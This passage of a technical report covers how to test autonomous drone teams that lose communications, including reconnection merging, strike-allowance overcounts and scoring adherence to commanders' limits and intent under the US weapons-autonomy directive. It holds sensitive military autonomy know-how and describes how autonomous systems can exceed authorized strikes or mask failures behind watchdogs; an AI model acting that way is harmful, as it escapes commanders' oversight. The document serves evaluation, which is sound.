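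The same limitation applies to *Swarm Choreography Made Simple* (2026), which reports a formation flight by five drones in Toulouse on February 26, 2026. Each drone needs to exchange information only with its two closest neighbors, but one ground computer did the calculations for all five, and the researchers did not study the effect of delays. *SwarmNxt* (2026) reports that six drones flew for a combined total of about two hours without a collision, but they lost only 0.2% of their packets.

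Phillips and colleagues flew with much worse links. Their eight quadcopters received an average of about 60% of the expected messages over a mesh radio, and each sent only about two messages a second. Every half second, each drone calculated the space it could occupy over the next four seconds and broadcast the result. If a teammate's space overlapped with its own, it braked. The researchers forced conflicts by ordering all the drones to fly to the same point. The system detected all 140 conflicts, on average 3.2 seconds before a collision would have happened.

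However, the full group of eight flew together only six times, so even with no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 39%. The researchers also calculated a 99% chance that at least one of five consecutive messages would arrive (1 − 0.4⁵), which assumes that losses are independent. If the same 40% loss came in bursts averaging seven messages, all five would fail about 22% of the time instead of 1%. The experiment also measured separation rather than cohesion, and drones that brake and hover stay safely apart but stop following the group.

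None of these outdoor experiments cut the links between drones by set amounts and measured how far the group spread. Testers could do this by flying the same flock several times, with its onboard software discarding none, 50%, 90% or all of the incoming messages, and plotting dispersion and information age for each run.

### Setting thresholds from the mission

A search team would fail a dispersion limit designed for a tight formation, even though Karakasis and Saad treat spreading out as part of searching well. The table gives examples of how requirements can follow from the mission.

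| Mission | What to require | What not to count as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Flying in close formation | Nearest-neighbor distances within set limits throughout | Lost radio links, if the drones can track one another by camera |
| Searching a wide area and reporting at the end | Every drone back in contact by a set time | Wide spacing and long silences |
| Sending live reports to an operator | Information from every drone no older than a set limit | Large distances between drones |
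| Watching two sites at once | Each group connected within itself | No contact between the groups |

Testers can cover all these cases with one score if they list in advance which pairs of drones need to share information:

required contact = required pairs with recent enough information / all required pairs

Eight drones form 28 pairs. If the plan sends them to two sites in groups of four, only the 12 pairs within the groups need contact. A team that keeps both groups connected would score 100% on those 12 pairs, but 43% if testers counted all 28.

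The age limit also depends on what the information is for. Two drones flying toward each other, each at 8 meters a second, close a 30-meter gap in under two seconds, so collision avoidance needs positions more recent than that. A drone that only needs to know which areas its teammates have finished might be able to use information several minutes old.

Each planned split should have a set length. If two groups are supposed to be apart for 15 minutes but stay apart for 25, the extra ten minutes count against the team. How well the groups then recover is a separate test. When the software can choose to split the team, each drone should log that decision before contact ends so that testers can tell a deliberate split from an accidental one.

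## Testing what happens when separated groups reconnect

Suppose eight drones split into two groups of four for 15 minutes, and each group keeps updating its world models with what it senses and does. When the link returns, the groups have different records of the same area, even if every drone has behaved correctly. Databases with copies in several places have the same problem. *Conflict-free Replicated Data Types* (Preguiça, 2018) explains that systems that let copies differ for a while need a way to merge the changes afterward. A drone team has to merge its records in flight, and the right method depends on the kind of record.

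| Record | How the groups come to differ | What a correct merge does |
|---|---|---|
| Target positions | One group sees a truck move, and the other keeps its old position | Uses the new evidence without counting old sightings twice |
| Finished tasks | Each group finishes tasks that the other still lists as open | Combines the two lists of finished tasks |
| Team membership | Each group may write off the other as lost | Restores the drones that are still flying, but not one that crashed during the split |
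| Maps | Each group maps different ground | Lines the maps up using places that both groups have seen |
| Each drone's own position | Without satellite navigation, each drone's error grows separately | Corrects the drone's position and everything it reported from there |

An error in a drone's own position also spreads to its other records. If its position estimate is 80 meters off, so is every target location it reports, and the reunited team may list one truck as two trucks 80 meters apart.

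### Splitting a team on purpose

Testers can create a partition in five steps:

1. Fly the whole team with working links until the drones' world models match, and save a copy of each.
2. Make each drone's onboard software discard every message that began in the other group, including relayed ones.
3. Give the groups different events. For example, group A sees a truck drive away, group B finds a new one, each group finishes several tasks, and one of group A's drones lands to imitate a crash. At least one known target should stay out of sight of both groups, to check whether the merge creates false confidence about it.
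4. Restore the link for a set time.
5. Log every drone's world model about once a second throughout, along with the records that went into each merge and the result.

CODE's White Force Network could do much of this. However, it deletes messages based on the receiver's distance from a jammer, so testers would need to add a rule based on the sender's group. Scheidt and colleagues report that the network's airborne part recorded incoming messages, waypoints and the aircraft's state. A partition test also needs to record each drone's world model, since two drones can receive the same messages and store different conclusions.

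Each scenario needs two comparison runs, one in which the team never splits and one in which the link never returns. If the reunited team does no better than the team that stayed apart, merging did not improve performance. *Robust Multi-Agent Target Tracking in Intermittent Communication Environments via Analytical Belief Merging* (Abdelnaby, Honor and Leahy, 2026) includes simulations of both continuous contact and no contact.

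Testers should also vary the speed and duration of the restored link. In *MEF-Explore* (2025), robots merge their maps when they are close enough for a fast link but share only their positions at longer range, so they can regain contact without regaining a common map. Liu and Zhang prove that their rescue drones will not start a task a teammate has already finished, but only within a group that stays connected until its members have exchanged records. Some runs should therefore break the link again halfway through the exchange.

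### What to measure

Disagreement at reconnection compares the records of two drones from different groups:

disagreement = records on which they differ / records that either one holds

Suppose one drone lists ten targets, the other lists eight, and six targets appear on both lists. The other six each appear on only one list, so the drones disagree on half of the 12 targets. Testers have to decide beforehand how far apart two positions must be to count as different.

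Time to agree runs from when the link returns until disagreement falls below a set limit for every pair of drones and stays there. Without the requirement that disagreement stay below the limit, testers could record success while the drones are still swapping old and new records.

A wrong merge replaces a newer record with an older one, combines two real objects into one record, or leaves one object listed as two. Testers need their master list to count these errors, because the drones' own records can't reveal an error they all share.

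The count of repeated tasks should include only repeats that began after the link returned. If group B repeats group A's work during the split, the cause is the lost link, but if it starts doing so five minutes after reconnecting, the merge probably failed. A task is dropped when nobody does it because each group's records wrongly show that the other has done it or will do it. An outdated auction claim can cause this.

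Drones can also be reassigned needlessly. Liu and Zhang point out that when groups reconnect, older allocation methods compare the drones' current bids and ignore the distance each has already flown. A drone may lose its task just before arriving, when it is too late to reach another task before that task's deadline. Liu and Zhang's software prevents this by locking a task to its drone once the drone is within a set distance, such as 50 meters. Testers can count these late reassignments and measure the flight distance wasted.

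Some information matters only to certain drones, so a team-wide average can hide a serious delay. *DORA* (Diller, Cladera and colleagues, 2026) measured the time from when a drone first saw an object to when news of it reached a teammate able to judge the object's importance. In the field test, one drone found simulated cars at 0, 50, 95, 132 and 333 seconds and exchanged data with a base station at 58, 270 and 579 seconds. The reports therefore took between 8 and 246 seconds to arrive, with an average of 125.

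DORA's drones decide when to stop exploring and make contact by estimating how far their information has diverged from what a teammate probably knows. In simulations of an office park with two drones, the average delay was 184 seconds, compared with 731 for a method that made contact after a fixed time. On a sparse farm, DORA was slightly slower than the fixed-time method. Its estimate compares the likely number of objects of each type, which works on board because the teammate's presumed records are a subset of the drone's own. Testers should compare the objects themselves, because two groups that each know of five cars would have matching counts even if the cars were different.

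The robots in *Multi Robot Coordination in Highly Dynamic Environments* (2025) also store a model of what each teammate believes and predict how it changes when no messages arrive. Testers can compare these predictions with the teammates' logs. A drone that wrongly assumes a teammate knows about a target may never report the target to that teammate.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Before a split, every drone estimates that a parked truck is at a certain point, with a variance of 4 square meters. Variance is the average squared error, so the typical error is 2 meters. During the split, nobody sees the truck again. When the groups reconnect, each receives the other's estimate. If the software treats the two as independent, it combines them with the standard formula:

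1 / merged variance = 1/4 + 1/4, so merged variance = 2

The team now reports a more precise position for the truck, although it has gained no new information. *Exploiting Structure for Optimal Multi-Agent Bayesian Decentralized Estimation* (2023) calls this "rumor propagation". The overconfidence grows with every reconnection. If the groups split and rejoin five times without seeing the truck, the reported variance falls to 0.125.

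Suppose a drone then gets a fresh sighting, also with a variance of 4, that places the truck 3 meters from the old position. The team should move its estimate 1.5 meters, halfway to the new position. Because its claimed variance is 0.125, it instead gives the new sighting a weight of only 0.125/4.125, or 3%, and moves the estimate by 9 centimeters.

Covariance intersection is a cautious merging rule for estimates whose shared history is unknown. Instead of adding the two terms in full, it takes a weighted average of them:

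1 / merged variance = ω/4 + (1 − ω)/4, so merged variance = 4

The software chooses the weight ω, from 0 to 1, that makes the merged estimate as precise as possible. Here every choice gives 4. Cros, Amblard and colleagues (2024), in *Split Covariance Intersection with Correlated Components for Distributed Estimation*, call such rules conservative because they are guaranteed not to underestimate the error. The guarantee assumes that the input estimates don't understate their own errors.

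The rule is less useful when the groups really have learned something new.

| What the groups know | Variance if treated as independent | Correct variance | Variance with covariance intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both inherit one estimate of variance 4 and learn nothing | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Both inherit that estimate, then each makes a new sighting of variance 4 | 1 | 1.33 | 2 |
| Each has its own independent estimate of variance 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

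*Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) describes this loss of precision as a consequence of not knowing how the estimates are related. Covariance intersection can still help when the groups know different things. If group A's variance is 1 from north to south and 9 from east to west, and group B's is the reverse, equal weights give a variance of 1.8 in both directions.

Software can find the correct value in the middle row by tracking which sightings went into each estimate and counting the inherited one only once, but this becomes cumbersome in large networks. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends exchanging what each new measurement added, where possible, instead of finished estimates. It also recommends checking whether claimed errors match real ones. Testers who know a target's true position can calculate

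consistency ratio = squared error / claimed variance

For position along one line, this ratio should average about 1. In the example, the average squared error is still 4 but the reported variance is 2, so the ratio averages 2. If testers take one target from each of 30 independent runs, software that reports its variance correctly and has normally distributed errors would average between 0.56 and 1.57 in 95% of such trials. An average of 2 would therefore reveal the double counting. An average well below 1 indicates that the merge overstates its uncertainty. A partition test should include all three cases in the table, because software that always treats estimates as independent would pass a test that used only the last one.

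### When an old record comes back

Suppose both groups see a truck at a crossroads at 9:58 and lose contact with each other at 10:00. At 10:05, group A sees that the truck has gone and deletes it from its list. Group B never returns to the crossroads. When the link comes back at 10:20, group B's list contains the truck and group A's does not. If the software combines the lists, the truck reappears, and a drone may fly to attack an empty crossroads.

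Combining lists works for finished tasks because they stay finished. Liu and Zhang's drones merge their lists this way. Combining lists is less safe for searched areas, since a truck can drive into an area after a drone has searched it.

One remedy is to replace the deleted record with a timestamped deletion marker. The software then compares group A's marker from 10:05 with group B's sighting from 9:58 and keeps the marker. But if group B's clocks are ten minutes fast, the sighting is stamped 10:08 and the truck's record comes back. The record also comes back if the software discards deletion markers after ten minutes to save memory, because the marker is gone by 10:20. Testers should deliberately set some clocks wrong and make at least one split last longer than the software's longest expiry time.

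Version histories list the changes behind each record, so drones can merge records without relying on clocks. Group A's history contains everything in group B's plus the deletion, so the drones keep the deletion. A single count of changes is not enough. Liu and Zhang warn that two drones can have the same count but different lists of finished tasks, so software that exchanges records only when the counts differ may never merge the lists.

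Comparing histories doesn't resolve the conflict if group B sees a truck at the crossroads again during the split, because each history then contains a change that the other lacks. A "last writer wins" rule keeps the change with the later timestamp, which brings back the clock problem. *Semantic Conflict Model for Collaborative Data Structures* (2026) describes an alternative, the multi-value register, which keeps both values so that the choice can be made later. A drone team could respond to the conflict by sending a drone to check the crossroads.

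These rules can be part of conflict-free replicated data types, which are data structures designed to merge automatically. Almeida (2023) explains in *Approaches to Conflict-free Replicated Data Types* that copies remain usable during a partition, and that copies that have received the same updates end up equivalent, whatever order the updates arrived in. This guarantees agreement but does not ensure that the updates are true, so if one drone sends a deliberately false record with a late timestamp or a plausible history, the others may all adopt it.

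### Merging maps after broken links

Robots without satellite navigation can build a map and work out their position on it at the same time. To join two robots' maps, the software looks for a place that both have seen and uses this match, called a loop closure, to align the maps, so a false match misaligns them.

Several teams built shared maps underground in DARPA's Subterranean Challenge, a robotics competition that ended in 2021. *Resilient and Distributed Multi-Robot Visual SLAM* (Tian, Chang and colleagues, 2023) describes LAMP, one of the mapping systems from the Challenge, as centralized. The paper's own system, Kimera-Multi, instead lets each cluster of connected robots correct its own maps.

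Researchers drove as many as eight ground robots around and beneath the MIT campus, covering almost eight kilometers in the longest experiment. They then replayed recordings from these drives on real robots connected by a wireless network, while software cut the links in controlled ways. In one scenario, each robot lost contact three times at random for 90 seconds. In another, robots could connect only within 75 meters of each other, so separate clusters formed.

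The random cuts delayed the correction of position errors. When clusters could work separately, the robots in the tunnels corrected some errors while out of contact with the base, and they did better than when they could communicate only near the base. This is good evidence that a group can improve its map during a split, although Tian and colleagues ran each scenario only three times.

In the experiment that mixed indoor and outdoor routes, joining the maps with the distributed calculation took an average of 174 seconds even with full links, while a central computer averaged under two seconds. The distributed calculation's final position error was 7.7 meters, compared with 5.8 for the central computer. If reconnected robots had only 90 seconds of contact, the average calculation would not finish. A trial should therefore include contact periods both shorter and longer than the merge takes.

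If the robots stop the calculation sooner, they can agree on a bad map. In one live test, Tian and colleagues let the robots stop once their position estimates were changing only slightly, and part of the map ended up badly misplaced. The software also had to identify and reject many false matches, because only about 27% of the loop closures in the mixed experiment were accurate to within 10 centimeters and 10 degrees.

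In *Multi-Robot Decentralized Collaborative SLAM in Planetary Analogue Environments*, Lajoie, Soma and colleagues (2026) drove three robots around the Canadian Space Agency's imitation Martian terrain. The robots tended to lose contact at about 40 meters apart. While connected, each pair could exchange roughly 5 to 20 megabits a second. This was enough to merge the maps at first, but as the maps overlapped more, the software found more possible matches and needed more capacity than the links had.

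Robots that have been apart for a long time build up a backlog of such matches. At 10 megabits a second, they can transfer at most about 38 megabytes in a 30-second meeting. Lajoie and colleagues' software therefore first sends the matches most likely to improve the map. They ran it after the drive, on recorded data, so the experiment shows what the links could have carried but not how a live team would have handled the backlog.

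The merged estimates were off by an average of 3.74 meters. The software also found 381 matching points between two similar-looking places that were 17.28 meters apart. If the team accepted that match, its maps could agree with one another and still be wrong. Only an independent position source, such as the satellite receivers that Lajoie and colleagues used for comparison, would reveal the mistake.

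### Agreeing on a false picture

Suppose two drones are looking for a truck hidden in a wood. Drone A has had a false alarm at a quarry, so its world model gives the quarry an 80% chance and the wood 5%. Drone B's gives the quarry 10% and the wood 60%. If they reconnect and average their estimates, both give the quarry 45% and the wood 32.5%. Their disagreement falls to zero, but both fly to the quarry, whereas Drone B was heading for the wood before the merge.

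*Entropy-Gated Belief Coordination for Decentralized Multi-Agent Search Under Intermittent Communication* (Abdelnaby and Leahy, 2026) scores a team by the average probability its members assign to the target's true location. This measures correctness rather than agreement, but in the example the merge leaves it unchanged at 32.5%. Testers should also log which target location each drone rates most likely, because that shows the harm immediately.

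Their earlier paper with Honor reports 32,400 simulated searches by two or three agents. Exact averaging of the agents' probabilities succeeded in 86% of cases, while multiplying them succeeded in 75%. With multiplication, one agent that gives a location zero probability rules it out for the whole team, even if the target moves there later. Success fell to 62% when a numerical solver approximated the average, partly because rounding a small probability to zero also rules out the location permanently. Testers should therefore use the drones' actual merging code, since a simulation of the same rule may behave differently.

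Abdelnaby and colleagues also tested a rule that gives more weight to agents that have visited a location more often. With poor sensors, which gave false alarms 20% of the time and missed the target 30% of the time, the rule raised success from 77% to 88%. It helps most when another agent has searched the location more thoroughly than the mistaken agent has. If drone A has visited the quarry once and drone B never has, A's false alarm still gets a weight of two-thirds.

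With exact averaging, perfect sensors produced a lower success rate (86%) than slightly noisy ones (97%). This is probably because a perfect sensor sets an empty location's probability to exactly zero, but some of the simulated targets moved and could enter that location later. A reconnection test with only stationary targets would not reveal this problem.

Abdelnaby and Leahy then asked whether a team should always merge when it can. In 103,680 simulated searches, agents made contact at random intervals. With plain averaging, the score rose slightly, from 0.179 to 0.200, as the average interval grew from 5 steps to 200. They attribute this to agents all searching the same places when they merge early.

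The best method tested waits until the agents have narrowed down the target's location, then merges and sends them toward the likeliest places. It scored 0.300 and found the target in 88% of searches, compared with 0.189 and 83% for plain averaging. Most of the gain came from sending the agents toward the likeliest places. Without that change, waiting to merge scored 0.225, not significantly better than the 0.218 for visit weighting without waiting. This is weak evidence for delaying a merge, and a drone that needs a teammate's position to avoid a collision can't wait anyway.

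When the researchers adjusted the merged estimates to give less weight to beliefs formed during a long blackout, the score fell to 0.021. The adjustment weakened correct beliefs as much as false ones.

A team can find the target without knowing where it is. When the target moved at random, the best method found it in 93% of searches but scored only 0.003, because the agents had mostly come across it while searching the area. To test the merge itself, evaluators can give one group a false detection just before the link returns, then measure how many drones pursue it and how long the team takes to discard it.

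## Testing whether the team keeps to its orders while out of contact

Drones can agree on an accurate picture of the battlefield and still do something their commander never allowed. Their orders consist of delegated constraints and the commander's intent. Delegated constraints are limits the commander sets before contact is lost, such as an area, a time, a target list or a maximum number of actions. Intent matters when the orders no longer fit the situation. Testers can use a log to check whether the drones stayed within their limits, but people have to judge whether the drones followed the intent, because that depends on what the commander would have wanted.

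### Turning limits into checks

Suppose a team is allowed to attack trucks from one convoy, inside a square one kilometer on a side, before 10:30, with no more than two strikes.

| Limit | The team fails if | What would tempt it to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Any drone's true position is outside the square | A valuable truck just beyond the boundary |
| Time | An attack is still under way at 10:30 | A truck that appears at 10:29 |
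| Targets | A drone attacks anything outside the convoy | An identical truck parked nearby |
| Number | The whole team makes more than two strikes | More than two permitted trucks within reach |

A run is evidence that the team will keep to a limit only if the team had a reason to break it. Suppose a team stays inside the square in all 60 runs, but only 10 of those runs had a valuable truck beyond the boundary. The 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate in that situation is 26%, based on those 10 runs, rather than the 5% that all 60 would give.

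Testers should judge a drone by its true position, even if its own estimate has drifted. A careful drone without satellite navigation therefore keeps a margin inside the boundary:

margin = largest likely position error + distance needed to turn

At 20 meters a second and a 30-degree bank, a drone turns in a circle with a radius of about 71 meters. If its position estimate could be off by 80 meters, it needs a margin of 151 meters on every side, which leaves 49% of the square to fly in. If the error grows to 450 meters, the margin exceeds half the width of the square, and the drone could leave the square while turning, wherever it starts. Runs should therefore last long enough to show whether the drones pull back as their errors grow, and whether they leave the mission when no safe space remains.

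The software that enforces a limit also has to be on the drone. Lutz and colleagues describe how the Navy's Atlantic Test Range adopted the boundary checks from the test system TACE. The range wanted to keep drones inside a corridor between two blocks of restricted airspace without adding a processor to the aircraft, so it used the checks as a decision aid for the operator on the ground. The software performed well in its demonstration, but a warning is no help when the operator can't reach the drone to turn it back. A test without violations under such a system is therefore not evidence that drones will stay within their limits when out of contact.

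### What the US directive requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) applies only to armed systems. It requires weapons to complete their engagements within a time and area "consistent with commander and operator intentions". A weapon that can't do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input". A team without a link can't get that input, so it must end the engagement. Testers can check this by cutting the link during a mock attack and having the target drive out of the permitted area.

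Until 2023, the department explicitly barred a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform from selecting new targets by itself after its communications degraded or failed. The 2023 directive has no separate rule for lost communications, although it lists "communications degradation" and jamming among the causes of failure.

The current definitions lead to a similar result. A semi-autonomous weapon may engage only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular formation of tanks, but not every tank of a certain model. Software that attacks any tank of a certain model after losing contact is therefore operating as an autonomous weapon, which usually needs senior officials' approval before development and again before fielding. The test with the identical truck in the table above checks this distinction.

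Planners need to check which version of the directive applies. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* gives January 2023 as the most recent update, but the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, dated June 5, 2026, gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until September 3, to issue a new one. It also ordered yearly reviews of the directive, and according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), other key national security guidance will be reviewed yearly too. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the secretary that month to ask how the department would limit the risks if a revision shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. Testers can prepare for a change in wording by recording each run in enough detail to score it again under new rules.

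### How a team can break a limit that no drone breaks

A team of eight drones is allowed two strikes in total. Each drone is programmed to hold fire once it knows of two strikes. Before any strike, jamming splits the team into two groups of four. Each group finds two trucks and strikes both. The team has made four strikes, two more than allowed, although every drone's log shows that it obeyed the rule.

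If the allowance is K, the team has made a strikes before the split, and it separates into g groups, the worst case is

total strikes = a + g × (K − a)

If the team had made one strike before it split, the two groups could bring the total to three. Eight drones that all lost contact with one another before any strike could make 16, if they had enough weapons and targets.

The commander can prevent this by dividing the allowance before the team separates, giving each group one permission. The team then can't make more than two strikes, however long the split lasts. But if both trucks are near the same group, that group can strike only one, even though the other group's permission goes unused.

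| Where the permitted trucks are | Strikes if each group counts only its own | Strikes with one permission per group |
|---|---|---|
| Two near each group | 4, over the limit | 2 |
| One near each group | 2 | 2 |
| Two near one group, none near the other | 2 | 1, with one permission stranded |

A trial with one truck near each group would not distinguish the two designs. To expose the overcount, testers have to put at least two trucks near each group. To expose stranded permission, they should put two trucks near one group and none near the other. If two trucks are each equally likely to be near either group, they will be near the same group half the time. The divided allowance then strands a permission, so the team averages 1.5 strikes instead of two. The commander has to decide whether a limit that always holds is worth that loss.

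Jamming rarely splits a team into the planned groups, so the software may have to give the permissions to individual drones. If two of the eight drones each hold one permission and the team splits randomly into two groups of four, both permissions end up in the same group 43% of the time.

When drones pass permissions to one another by radio, a lost message can also leave two drones holding the same permission. This happens if the sender keeps its permission until the receiver confirms the transfer, and the confirmation is lost. If the sender instead deletes its permission before sending it, a lost message can lose the permission but can't duplicate it. Testers should therefore cut the radio link after the permission arrives but before the confirmation gets back to the sender.

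A drone can also go silent while it holds a permission. An expiry time stops the drone from using the permission after that time, but its teammates still can't tell whether it used the permission earlier, so they can't safely issue a replacement.

Finally, testers should reconnect the groups after each has made one strike. Each group's count will be one, so software that keeps the larger count will record one strike instead of two and allow a third. Adding the counts is also wrong if both include a strike from before the split, because it counts that strike twice. The drones need to merge lists of individual strikes.

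### Why a watchdog's rescue is a failure

A watchdog that overrides the autonomy can make the autonomy look more obedient than it is. Suppose the autonomy heads out of its area in six of 60 runs, a failure rate of 10%, and the watchdog turns it back every time. A report of "no violations in 60 runs" would be true only of the two together, and would support an upper limit of 5% on the failure rate of the two together. The upper limit on the watchdog's own failure rate is 39%, because it had to act only six times.

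Testers should log each rescue as a failure by the autonomy and a success by the watchdog. Otherwise nobody will know how often the autonomy depends on a device that may be missing or different in the combat version.

Lutz and colleagues explain that the test director chooses the watchdog's limits and responses before the test. These protect the range and may be stricter than the commander's orders, so a drone could trigger the watchdog while still inside its mission area. Testers can avoid this ambiguity by including the range limits in the autonomy's orders, with its boundary set slightly inside the watchdog's. If the watchdog then intervenes, the autonomy has already crossed a boundary it was ordered to stay within.

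A rescue also leaves the team's other limits only partly tested. If the watchdog ends a 20-minute run after five minutes, the run does not show whether the team would have kept to its time limit or strike allowance for the remaining 15.

### Orders that expire or no longer fit

The directive requires a weapon to finish its engagement before its permission ends. If an attack takes 40 seconds and the permission ends at 10:30, the drone must start by 10:29:20. If its clock could be ten seconds slow, it must start by 10:29:10 on that clock. Testers should set one drone's clock slow and present a target shortly before the deadline.

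A change to an order may reach only part of the team. If the operator extends the deadline from 10:30 to 11:00 but half the drones lose contact before the message arrives, those drones should still stop at 10:30, even if they can see their teammates continuing. A cancellation that reaches only half the team is more dangerous, because the rest may keep attacking. When the groups meet, the cancellation has to replace the old permission, but a badly designed merge could restore the permission to the whole team, as with the truck that reappeared on the target list. Testers can reconnect the groups with a permitted target in view and count the attacks that begin before every drone has stopped.

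An order can also become wrong after the drones lose contact, even if they stay within its limits. For example, an ambulance might park beside a permitted truck. The area, the time, the target and the number of strikes would all still be acceptable, so testers who checked a log of only those would find no violation. The attack could still be an unintended engagement, which the directive defines to include collateral damage beyond what is consistent with the commander's intent. A commander could add a limit, such as no people within 200 meters, but can't foresee every such case.

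The drones therefore need a safe way to stop. They might abandon the attack, circle, fly to a meeting point or return to base. Each option has risks. For example, the route home may cross a closed area, and circling drains the battery. Testers should also introduce the change at different moments, because a drone that can turn back during its approach may be unable to recall a weapon after releasing it.

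Testers should publish results for runs that call for stopping separately from results for runs that call for continuing. A team that always returns home will never attack the wrong target, but it will fail every run in which it should have continued. If the two kinds of run are equally common, its combined score will be 50%, which hides this pattern. The directive rules out always returning home as a solution, because it defines minimizing failure as meeting the mission's objectives at acceptable risk, not as never engaging targets.

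### Scoring intent

Testing whether the team follows the intent of its orders requires scenarios in which carrying out the literal task would no longer serve its purpose. It also requires matching scenarios in which the literal task is still right, because otherwise software that improvises at every opportunity will score too well. In the examples below, the team has lost contact with its commander but can send a drone back with a message.

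| Order and purpose | What changes | What officers would probably want |
|---|---|---|
| Watch the north road to warn the base of a convoy | The convoy takes the south road, inside the permitted area | Follow the convoy and send a drone back with a warning |
| The same | One truck, possibly a decoy, takes the south road | Keep watching the north road |
| The same | The convoy leaves the permitted area | Stay inside and send a drone back with its last position |
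| Search 12 sectors for a missing crew | A drone finds the crew in the third sector | Send the location back before searching further |

Independent officers should write down the acceptable actions for each scenario before they see any runs. If they can't agree, the order is ambiguous, and testers should rewrite it or report the scenario separately.

The officers then score replays without knowing which system produced them. The replays might come from the new software, an older version that follows its last instructions, and human teams that had the same orders and lost contact at the same moment. All replays should use the same symbols and leave out names. Officers should first see only what the drones had detected when they made each decision, because someone who already knows the south road was a trap will judge the choice to follow it too harshly. After scoring, the officers can guess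 which system they were watching. If they guess better than chance, the replays contained clues, and the scores may reflect the officers' opinions of the software.

Agreement between officers can look better than it is. Suppose two officers each pass 32 of 40 runs and give the same verdict on 34. That is 85% agreement, but if each had passed 80% of runs at random, they would have agreed on 68% (0.8² + 0.2²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

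kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement between judges, corrected for chance, is (0.85 − 0.68) / 0.32, or 0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. With scores this inconsistent, a small difference between two systems could come from who judged them, so every replay should have several judges.

### Tight limits or broad intent

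Tight limits are useful because anyone with an accurate log can check whether the team kept to them. Gallego's letter says the directive ensures that weapons are "geographically delimited in use" and allow for termination, both of which testers can check. But tight limits can fail when circumstances change. For example, an order to watch the north road from 10:00 to 11:00 is useless if the convoy goes south. Adding exceptions is of limited help, since ten yes-or-no conditions already produce 1,024 combinations.

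Broad intent lets the drones respond to events that nobody listed, but it is much harder to score whether they followed it, and good results on 20 scenarios may not carry over to the next one. As with patterns of link loss, testers should keep some scenarios secret from the developers until the scored runs.

A commentary in War on the Rocks, a defense publication, argues that the phrase "human in the loop" falsely implies continuous oversight, which even existing conventional weapons lack. On this view, people exercise their judgment when they authorize force, before they deploy the weapon. That fits a mission without communications, but an officer who approves an attack 40 minutes ahead cannot judge how the situation changes in that time.

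Testers can measure how quickly an officer's approval goes out of date. They can pause recorded missions 5, 15 and 30 minutes after the loss of contact, show officers the true situation at that point and ask whether they would still give the same order. If nearly all officers would repeat the order after 5 minutes but only 60% would after 30, a 30-minute permission is too long for that mission.

The two approaches can work together if the limits cover what must never happen and the drones use intent to choose among the remaining actions. Testers should check the limits first when scoring, so a run that breaks a hard limit fails even if the officers admire the decision.

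### What CODE and a Swedish strike showed

DARPA reported that in CODE's 2018 tests, the drones "retained mission plan intent" when communications were degraded or denied, and pursued their objectives without live human direction. It did not define the phrase or publish a score for it. A drone could retain a plan simply by keeping it in memory. The mock attacks on targets that appeared during the mission suggest that these drones did more than that, but DARPA did not describe any scenario in which the plan conflicted with its purpose, or say that officers judged the drones' choices. It is therefore plausible that the drones can carry on with a mission while out of contact, but whether they understand its purpose is untested.

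*Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (InternetUA, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes a Swedish test in January 2026 of a single armed drone, a BAE Systems ALMA with software from the startup Scaleout Systems. Over a snow-covered range, the drone detected several objects, ranked an armored engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. People had set the mission's parameters and pressed a button to start it. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports that the drone relied on a map drawn by people.

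*Autonomous strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* (Downing, 2026) described the drone as having "zero external comms", but InternetUA reports that it stayed connected throughout, with a pilot on standby. Both could be right if onboard software chose the target and the link served only to let the pilot take over. In that case, the test showed that the drone could select a target without outside help, but not what it would do if the link failed.

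The strike is also weak evidence that the drone respected its map. If the most valuable vehicle was inside the permitted area, software that ignored the boundary would have chosen the same target. Testers could repeat the flight with the link cut and a higher-ranked vehicle just outside the boundary. They could also test whether the drone follows the commander's intent by making the highest-ranked vehicle an abandoned wreck, which would be worth nothing to the commander. They would need to repeat these tests many times, because after one success the failure rate could still be as high as 95%.

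Testers could repeat the US Navy's December 2025 flight with the virtual leader's orders cut off, and have a simulated enemy turn back just outside a patrol area to see whether the drones chase it.

### Orders given by voice

Perdix operators called plays, and OFFSET operators picked tactics on a screen. If commanders speak their orders instead, software has to turn the words into tasks and limits before the drones can follow them. The order "Watch the bridge until noon, and don't cross the river unless you lose the convoy" contains a place, a deadline, a boundary and an exception. If the software drops the exception, the drones will stay on their side of the river and let the convoy escape. The order is also unclear about whether the drones should leave the bridge at noon or be back at base by then.

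Testers can have officers write out the correct tasks and limits for each order in advance. Several people then speak each order over engine noise and radio static, and testers compare the software's version with the officers'. Software that scores well on individual limits can still score poorly on whole orders. If it gets each of five limits right 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all five right in only about 90% of orders.

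The software can read its version of the orders back for the commander to approve. Testers should insert deliberate errors in this readback and count how many the commander misses. They should also include vague orders, such as "hold off if the road looks busy", and record whether the software prompts the commander to define "busy" while it still has a link.

In some runs, testers should cut the link as soon as the commander approves the read-back, because any remaining mistake then lasts for the whole mission. They should score the software's translation of the order separately from the drones' behavior. If the software turns "two strikes" into "ten strikes" and the drones make five, the drones have stayed within the limit they received but exceeded the one the commander set.

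## Finding unexpected group behavior

A drone team can stay within every limit its commander set and still do something nobody planned. Emergent behavior is group behavior that arises from interactions among vehicles and that nobody programmed into any one of them. Researchers disagree about whether emergence is a property of the group or depends on what the observer knows.

*Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* (Vega and Nowzari, 2025) describes six evenly spaced objects moving around a circle. They might be parts of one rigid wheel, separate objects on preset paths, robots that turn one way when they see another robot and the other way when they don't, or robots that deliberately keep their places in a ring. A recording of their positions would look the same in all four cases.

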